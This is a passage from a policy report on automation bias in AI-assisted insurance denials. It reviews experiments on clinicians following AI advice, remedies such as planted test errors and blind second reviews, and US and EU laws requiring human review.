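Hiding the predictions recovered some of the lost accuracy, and clinicians stopped giving the extra unneeded treatments. But they missed needed treatments as often as when they saw the wrong prediction. Some may have assumed that a withheld prediction meant the patient didn't have the condition. The researchers had anticipated this, and before the first case with AI they made everyone in that group confirm that a withheld prediction didn't indicate whether the condition was present or absent.

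A similar misunderstanding could lead to wrongful denials. Suppose an insurer's software can't read part of a fax and leaves the physiotherapy field blank. A nurse who takes the blank to mean "none" may deny the requested surgery, even though the blank meant only that she should check the fax herself.

Experience with AI may reduce the problem. The share of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used this kind of tool at work, but by only 2 among those who had. The experienced group also included more physicians and older people, so experience may not explain the difference.

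The experiment also tested this remedy under more favorable conditions than real work would offer. Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' true diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. An insurer's software would have to estimate which of its answers were wrong, and would still show reviewers any errors to which it had assigned high confidence.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

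If reviewers anchor on the AI's output, a natural remedy is to have them decide before they see it. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 US doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis of each case before answering. The other answered first with ordinary resources such as Google, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

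| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing the AI's analysis | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, after revising | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who saw the AI first did significantly better. This result doesn't support the usual advice to decide before seeing the AI's answer. However, the AI was better than the unaided doctors and the researchers planted no errors, so the trial mostly measured how much people gain from good advice. Deciding first could still protect reviewers when the advice is bad.

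Answering before they saw the AI's analysis didn't protect doctors completely. Their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw the analysis, but fell in 8%.

The order also affected the AI's answers. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system, and in a sample of those cases the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI hadn't seen the doctor's answer. An insurer can avoid this by having the software finish its analysis before the reviewer starts and hiding it until she has recorded her view.

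Deciding first added an average of 92 seconds per case among doctors who followed the instructions. For a reviewer with 48 files a day, the same delay would add about 74 minutes a day.

The trial gave everyone the same short case descriptions, so it didn't test whether reviewers should read a 60-page record before its AI summary. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI in the treatment of severe infection, recommends that clinicians make their own assessment first, but as advice rather than a trial result. The reasoning is sound, because a nurse who has already found the physiotherapy note on page 40 will notice if the summary leaves it out, but she will also have done the reading that the summary was supposed to save her.

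Hiding the AI's answers altogether can also make people less accurate. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), some participants saw an AI model's two most likely answers to a hard question, while others worked through the question in smaller parts without seeing the model's answers. The second group scored 25 percentage points lower when the model was right, and there was no clear difference between the groups when it was wrong. The researchers think hiding the answers lowers the risk of overreliance, but in this experiment people missed a lot of good advice and got little measurable protection from the model's mistakes.

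### Explanations and sources

Explanations are supposed to help people check the AI's reasoning, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of GPT-4 output in a study of 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 patients.

| GPT-4's output | Change in accuracy, compared with no AI | Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
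|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, with a reason for each | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find the AI's errors, but their figures only partly support this. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with little or no explanation, so they probably improved mostly by following correct advice more often. The comparison is also rough, because GPT-4 was wrong about only four of the 20 patients when it gave this reasoning.

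The list of five diagnoses did much worse. The researchers suggest that a list can feel complete, so people stop thinking about possibilities that aren't on it. An insurer's software that listed five possible grounds for denying a request might have the same effect.

Sources are often more useful than explanations. Blanchard and colleagues found that explanations alone can make people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while links to sources tend to reduce reliance on incorrect ones. Sources make answers easier to check, but explanations can make them seem complete without helping people check them.

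But a source can also mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin disease on their own, then saw an AI system's answers with its sources and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

In 48 decisions, the doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but in only eight of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it.

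The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't randomly assign the supporting sources. Doctors judged the support for themselves, so those the AI had already persuaded may have read the sources more generously. An insurer could still easily run into this problem. For example, a genuine quotation from an outdated policy would seem to support a wrongful denial. Showing the policy's date and linking to the current version would help more than a longer explanation.

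### Planted errors and other monitoring

Whatever remedy an insurer chooses, it needs to find out whether its own reviewers catch more errors. Counting overrides won't tell it. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time and participants overrode 30.5% of its advice. For 1,000 recommendations, those rates give:

| | Accepted | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
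| AI right (750) | 542 | 208 |
| AI wrong (250) | 153 | 97 |

About two-thirds of the 305 overrides would be rejections of correct advice. More detailed displays of the AI's advice changed how often people followed it, but didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad.

Time per file has a similar weakness. In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, people who spent longer on the detailed pages tended to choose better applicants, but the warning that made people open more of those pages didn't improve their choices.

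Records would be more useful if they included the reviewer's first opinion. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then checking for changes from correct to incorrect and from incorrect to correct. This works only if the reviewer decides before seeing the AI's answer and someone later establishes which answer was right.

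Planted test files avoid the second difficulty because the insurer already knows the answer. It can take an old file, add a wrong recommendation and put it in a reviewer's queue. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality says in its guidance on AI that people become less vigilant when a system rarely makes mistakes, and so miss the few it does make. Planted errors also address this problem. Kupfer and colleagues suggest using them for this reason and telling people when they overlook one, but their experiment didn't test the idea.

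Planting errors takes much less work than auditing thousands of files to find 100 real ones. An insurer could give 50 reviewers two files each, with one planted error per file. At ten minutes per file, the reviews would take about 17 hours. If the reviewers caught 54 of the 100 errors, the insurer could be fairly confident that they catch between 44% and 64% of such errors. Two files are too few to judge any one reviewer, so the insurer shouldn't use the results to discipline people.

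The result of a test with planted errors would also depend on which errors the insurer chose. Reviewers might catch every wrong date but miss a treatment that the summary left out, so the planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones. The test also needs correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The insurer has to remove the test files before they trigger a letter or a payment.

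A blind second review can find errors that nobody thought to plant. A second reviewer takes a random sample of denials and decides each one without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision. If she finds that 26 of 200 denials were wrong, the error rate among all denials is probably between about 8% and 18%. At ten minutes each, those 200 reviews would take about 33 hours. She still can't see records that the hospital never sent, such as a physiotherapy note, so for some files the insurer would also have to ask the hospital for more records.

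Insurers may already do some of this privately. But Mello told Stanford Health Policy that insurers complain of being unfairly vilified without sharing the information that would show AI is benefiting their customers. Results from planted files would be good to publish first, because they measure the reviewers directly and the totals wouldn't reveal any patient's details.

### What the Stanford researchers propose

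Mello and colleagues want insurers and hospitals to teach frontline staff at least the basics of their tools' strengths, weaknesses, common errors and biases, so that they know "when and where vigilance is needed". This training is closer to the failure descriptions in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment than to a general course on AI, so the evidence for it is somewhat better.

They also want insurers to look beyond decision speed and denial rates when they monitor AI. Insurers should test for bias, collect staff reports of invented facts and make sure vendors update the software when coverage policies change. Tools that could wrongly signal that a request doesn't qualify should get the closest scrutiny.

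Their most demanding proposal would require insurers to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests. A medical professional would assess more complex requests without an AI-curated file summary or an AI recommendation to deny them.

One objection is that this gives up much of the time that AI saves, because complex files take longest to read. Mello and colleagues accept this loss, writing that a thorough human review before a denial is necessary "even if less time is saved". That is a judgement about priorities, not an estimate of the time lost, but a rough estimate is possible.

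Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests, and a reviewer needs 20 minutes for each without AI, or 12 minutes with an AI summary.

| Requests the software approves alone | Hours saved with summaries for the rest | Hours saved without summaries | Share of the saving given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 273 | 233 | 15% |
| 300 | 193 | 100 | 48% |

The proposal therefore costs an insurer less the more requests its software can safely approve. According to Stanford Health Policy, Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests from 2019 to 2023, so software may be able to approve many of them automatically. But some of those requests needed a person's judgement before approval.

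A stronger objection to the proposal is that AI can also help people make better decisions. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial and in Chanda and colleagues' experiment were more accurate after they saw the AI's analysis. A reviewer with no AI summary can't be misled by one, but she might miss a physiotherapy note on page 57 that the software would have found. An insurer could keep some of this benefit by having her read the record and write down her decision before she sees the AI's analysis. That would save little time, and it might not stop her from changing a right answer to a wrong one.

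Removing the summary and recommendation also wouldn't completely hide the software's assessment, because reviewers would still know that the software hadn't approved the files they received. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment missed more needed treatments when the AI merely stayed silent. An insurer could weaken this signal by sending reviewers some requests that the software would have approved, without saying which. Those extra reviews would take time, but the insurer could also use them to measure how often reviewers deny such requests.

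## Laws that require a human reviewer

US federal and state rules increasingly require a qualified person to make, or at least approve, any decision to deny care on medical grounds. They are much less specific about how long that person must spend on the file, what she must know about the software, or how to check whether she catches its mistakes. The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias, but its rules on human oversight mostly don't apply to insurance claims.

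### Medicare and Medicaid

In Medicare Advantage, a person with relevant medical expertise must make adverse determinations. The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services issued guidance on AI in February 2024. According to MACPAC's summary, insurers can use software to assist with decisions but can't deny coverage solely because of a prediction. The decision must be based on the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations or clinical notes.

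Under this guidance, an insurer couldn't stop paying for a nursing home on day 17 just because software had predicted a stay of 16.6 days. But a reviewer can still see the prediction before she reads the notes, so she could anchor on it. CMS later decided not to add more AI safeguards to its 2026 rule for these plans, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026).

Medicaid's rules are less clear. In private Medicaid plans, only "an individual who has appropriate expertise" in the patient's needs may issue a denial. "Individual" implies a person, but the rule doesn't mention software. No equivalent federal rule covers fee-for-service Medicaid, in which the state pays providers directly.

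In May 2026, all 17 MACPAC commissioners voted to recommend that CMS issue guidance saying that a person with appropriate expertise must review and authorise every full or partial denial on grounds of medical necessity, including those that software proposes. They also recommended that CMS extend the requirement to fee-for-service Medicaid. The recommendations, published in June, don't bind CMS and don't cover administrative denials, such as those for incomplete forms.

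MACPAC doesn't expect private plans to change much, because the plans say people already review their denials. The guidance would therefore mainly stop insurers from dropping human review, and would do less to improve existing reviews. MACPAC argues that reviewers can use their expertise to correct the software, but warns, citing Mello and colleagues, that risks may remain if reviewers aren't thorough or if the software presents requests in a way that encourages agreement. It also suggests that states use existing oversight powers to interview review staff and have plans demonstrate their software, which could help states look for these problems.

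### State laws

California passed the best-known state law, SB 1120, in September 2024. By December 2025, MACPAC counted seven states with laws on automation in prior authorization, six of which required human review of denials. Illinois is one of the six, but according to MACPAC's summary, the state's 2024 law requires a clinician to review appeals of automated denials, which helps only patients who appeal.

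RISE Health lists seven states that passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026, and Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) adds Minnesota. Together, the three lists include 15 states: Alabama, Arizona, California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Illinois, Indiana, Iowa, Maryland, Minnesota, Nebraska, Texas, Utah and Washington. The total depends on which laws are counted. Indiana's 2026 law, for example, covers downcoding, in which an insurer replaces the code on a bill with one that pays less. The Colorado, Georgia and Utah laws take effect in January 2027.

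The table compares the federal rules with three state laws, including Colorado's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) and the Washington law described in the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

| Rule | Who must decide or approve a denial | What the decision must draw on | What regulators or the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | A person with relevant medical expertise | The patient's history, the physician's recommendations or clinical notes | Prior authorization figures |
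| Private Medicaid plans | A person with appropriate expertise | Not specified for AI-assisted decisions | Prior authorization figures, denials and appeals |
| California SB 1120 | A licensed, clinically competent provider | The patient's own clinical information | The tool, if regulators ask to audit it |
| Colorado HB 26-1139 | A licensed or regulated professional competent in the clinical issues | The patient's clinical information and the plan's terms | How the insurer uses AI and who reviews its output |
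| Washington SB 5395 | A licensed physician or other health professional | The provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | The share of denials that AI aided |

None of these rules sets a minimum time for a review or requires the reviewer to know how the software fails.

Small differences in wording could matter a great deal. Iowa, Maryland and Nebraska prohibit using AI as the "sole basis" for a denial. If software recommends a denial and a nurse passes it to a doctor who signs after a glance, the insurer could argue that AI wasn't the sole basis because the doctor approved it. Utah's law makes that argument harder by requiring independent medical judgement and forbidding reviewers to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Arizona likewise requires a provider to review a request independently before the insurer denies it, according to the Kansas Legislative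 Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026). A pending Oklahoma bill would require human review but wouldn't require independent judgement or forbid reliance on the AI's output, according to Mondaq's *State legislatures consider oversight of artificial intelligence in health insurance decisions*.

Texas has the strictest wording. Its law bars automated systems from making an adverse determination "wholly or partly", according to the American Medical Association's *Issue brief state legislative update AI health care*. Read literally, the law might prevent software from even recommending a denial. But Texas allows AI for administrative support. If an AI summary counts as administrative support, a reviewer could comply with the law and still deny surgery because the summary left out the patient's six weeks of physiotherapy.

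To prevent that mistake, a law would have to make the reviewer read the record itself. Washington comes fairly close by requiring the reviewer to consider the patient's medical history, though an insurer might claim that a summary is enough. A Louisiana bill would have been clearer, requiring a physician who "personally reviewed the medical record" to sign each denial.

Another gap comes from how the laws define the systems they cover. The laws in California, Illinois and Texas cover both AI and fixed rules, while those in Arizona, Maryland and Nebraska cover only AI. A list-based system like Cigna's might fall outside the narrower laws even if its denials were as automatic as an AI system's. People across the groups MACPAC interviewed warned that inconsistent definitions could lead to too much regulation of basic tools or too little of riskier AI models. Advocates for patients and providers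 wanted a broad definition, because a narrow one could leave the risks of simple rules unaddressed.

Most of these laws concern health insurance, so they don't protect a driver when an adjuster refuses a repair claim. A New Jersey bill would stop AI from making the final decision to deny home, motor and flood claims, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation (Santiago, 2026, *New Jersey bill targets AI-powered insurance claim denials*).

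### Time, training and measurement

The time limits in these rules protect patients from long waits but don't keep reviewers from rushing. In 2026, the deadline for standard prior authorization decisions in private Medicaid plans fell from 14 days to seven. A shorter deadline makes busy periods harder to manage, although it doesn't reduce the average time per file if requests arrive steadily. Suppose two nurses have 4,800 working minutes a week between them, and 960 requests arrive one Monday, with none the following week. They can spend ten minutes on each request with a 14-day deadline, but only five with a seven-day deadline unless the insurer brings in more staff.

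The qualifications in the table are clinical. Colorado's reviewer must be competent to evaluate "the specific clinical issues involved", which should help her spot a medically absurd recommendation. But she can have that competence without knowing that the software often misses handwritten notes. A law could require insurers to give reviewers a list of each tool's known failures.

The new reporting rules cover the software's performance or claim outcomes, but not the reviewer's performance. Colorado insurers must periodically review the performance of their AI systems. Alabama requires an annual certification that covers accuracy monitoring. Maryland's insurance commissioner can investigate large increases in denials, but a tool that had always caused the same number of wrongful denials wouldn't produce an increase.

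Washington's figure on AI-aided denials has a similar limit. If an insurer denied 10,000 requests and AI aided 6,000 of those denials, the state would learn that the share was 60%, but not how many other recommended denials the reviewers had rejected or how many of the 6,000 were wrong. To find out, it would need override records and an independent check of a random sample of the denials.

By MACPAC's count, 25 states had also adopted the NAIC's model bulletin on AI. It covers insurers generally, not just health insurers, and calls for controls that match the risk a system poses to consumers. One factor it lists is how much people are involved in the final decision. Considering human involvement makes sense if reviewers catch errors, but an insurer could use a reviewer who rarely disagrees with the software to justify weaker controls on it. The NAIC is also piloting an evaluation tool to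 help regulators identify how insurers use AI and where it is vulnerable. When regulators use the tool, they could ask insurers for evidence that reviewers catch mistakes.

### Which patients the state laws reach

State laws don't cover many people with employer insurance. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, points out in InsuranceNewsNet's *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* that only the federal government can regulate self-insured plans, in which the employer pays the claims. Medicare Advantage plans also fall mainly under federal rules. The same company could therefore refuse the same operation to two patients in Seattle, and Washington's law would protect only one of them.

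The Trump administration is also trying to override some state AI laws. In December 2025, the president ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

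The Justice Department has already joined a lawsuit against Colorado's AI Act, a general law on automated decisions. Colorado replaced that act with a weaker version in May. The state's human review requirement for health insurers is a separate law, approved in June.

The leading bill in Congress, H.R. 9925, is less of a threat to laws requiring human review. It would stop states from placing certain new obligations on AI developers but would preserve rules for companies that deploy AI. An insurer that uses a vendor's tool is deploying it, so a state could probably still require a doctor to approve denials. Requirements to audit the software might be more likely to be blocked if courts read "developer" broadly. One of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November that states be allowed to keep laws more protective than the federal one.

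### The European Union's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Developers must enable those people "to remain aware" of automation bias. The Act appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). Under Article 14, overseers should also be able to understand the system's limits and override its output. Under Article 26, the company using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These articles come closer than the US rules to addressing whether a reviewer understands the tool and is free to disagree with it.

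The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight cover only high-risk systems. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, but not claims handling by private insurers. It also includes systems that public authorities use to grant or refuse essential benefits, including healthcare, so some public schemes may have to comply. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

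Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, an older EU law, may matter more for claims. It restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. In their guidance, European data protection regulators say that an insurer can't avoid the restriction through token human involvement, such as having someone routinely sign each decision. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

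Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the AI Act gives the duty on automation bias to the wrong party, or to only one of the right ones. The developer must enable awareness of the bias, but the bias occurs at the company using the system, whose organisation and incentives can contribute to it. For example, a vendor might add a screen explaining automation bias while the insurer gives each reviewer 200 files a day. Awareness may also have little effect, since the warning in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment didn't significantly improve people's choices.

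The duty would also be hard to enforce. Suppose a nurse accepts the software's recommendation to deny an operation. To prove automation bias, a regulator would have to show that the denial was wrong and that she would have decided differently without the software. It can be difficult to show that a denial was wrong in a borderline case, and a single file can't establish what she would have decided on her own. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on the bias. Regulators could then ask for evidence from tests on many files instead of trying to reconstruct one nurse's thinking.

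### Enforcement

Regulators can detect a missed deadline much more easily than a superficial review. In 2026, CMS took action over slow reviews by Vertix Health, which handles requests in Washington state for WISeR, Medicare's AI-assisted review pilot. Manatt reports that the company had missed the 72-hour limit for decisions. The action did not address whether the human reviews were superficial. If Vertix responded by hurrying its clinicians instead of hiring more, it could meet the deadline but catch fewer mistakes.

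The private lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth focus more on whether human review was real. But the remaining legal claims against UnitedHealth concern promises in its own insurance documents, so even a win for the patients wouldn't settle what the new state laws require.

### Does requiring a person help?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people often can't do the job these policies give them, so the policies create a false sense of security and help governments and vendors avoid responsibility when an algorithm causes harm.

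An insurer could benefit in the same way by telling a court or a journalist that a licensed clinician approved every denial, even if it gave her only one minute for each. The experiments on caseworkers, radiologists and other professionals support Green's doubts about people's ability to catch errors, although most participants caught some.

One argument for human review is that it makes someone accountable. Colorado's legislature declared that denials should come from clinicians "who are accountable for these decisions". Washington insurers must tell patients the credentials and specialty of the professional who oversaw a denial, so a patient can object if, for example, a dermatologist denied her heart surgery. This accountability is useful, but it could also leave clinicians blamed for the effects of a workload their employer chose. A California bill on patient care, AB 2575, would stop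 companies that develop or deploy AI from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden it.

A law that requires only a signature can't guarantee that anyone catches even gross errors, such as a denial that lists a patient as able to walk when her notes record that she has lost both legs. Another defence of such laws is that even a hurried person will catch these errors, which is plausible if the reviewer opens the notes. But the caseworkers in Los Angeles accepted many wrong suggestions on questions that most could answer unaided, and a doctor who signs 50 denials at once won't notice even an absurd one.

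Limiting software to approvals is easier to defend because it depends less on reviewers catching mistakes. Suppose software approves 700 of 1,000 requests and sends the other 300 to reviewers without a recommendation. Reviewers may still take the lack of approval as a bad sign, but they have no AI-written denial to accept. If the software recommends denying 60 of the 300, and 12 of those recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who accepts them all will wrongly deny care to 12 patients.

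Many of the state laws do not require this arrangement. They forbid software from denying care alone, but let it recommend a denial for a person to approve. The reviewer must then check the software's recommendation, a task Green doubts people can do.

Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, with evidence that any human oversight will work, and then to submit its reasons to public review. None of the US rules in the table requires an insurer to produce such evidence about its reviewers. A state could add that requirement by making insurers test reviewers on files with planted errors before using a new tool, and again whenever the tool changes.
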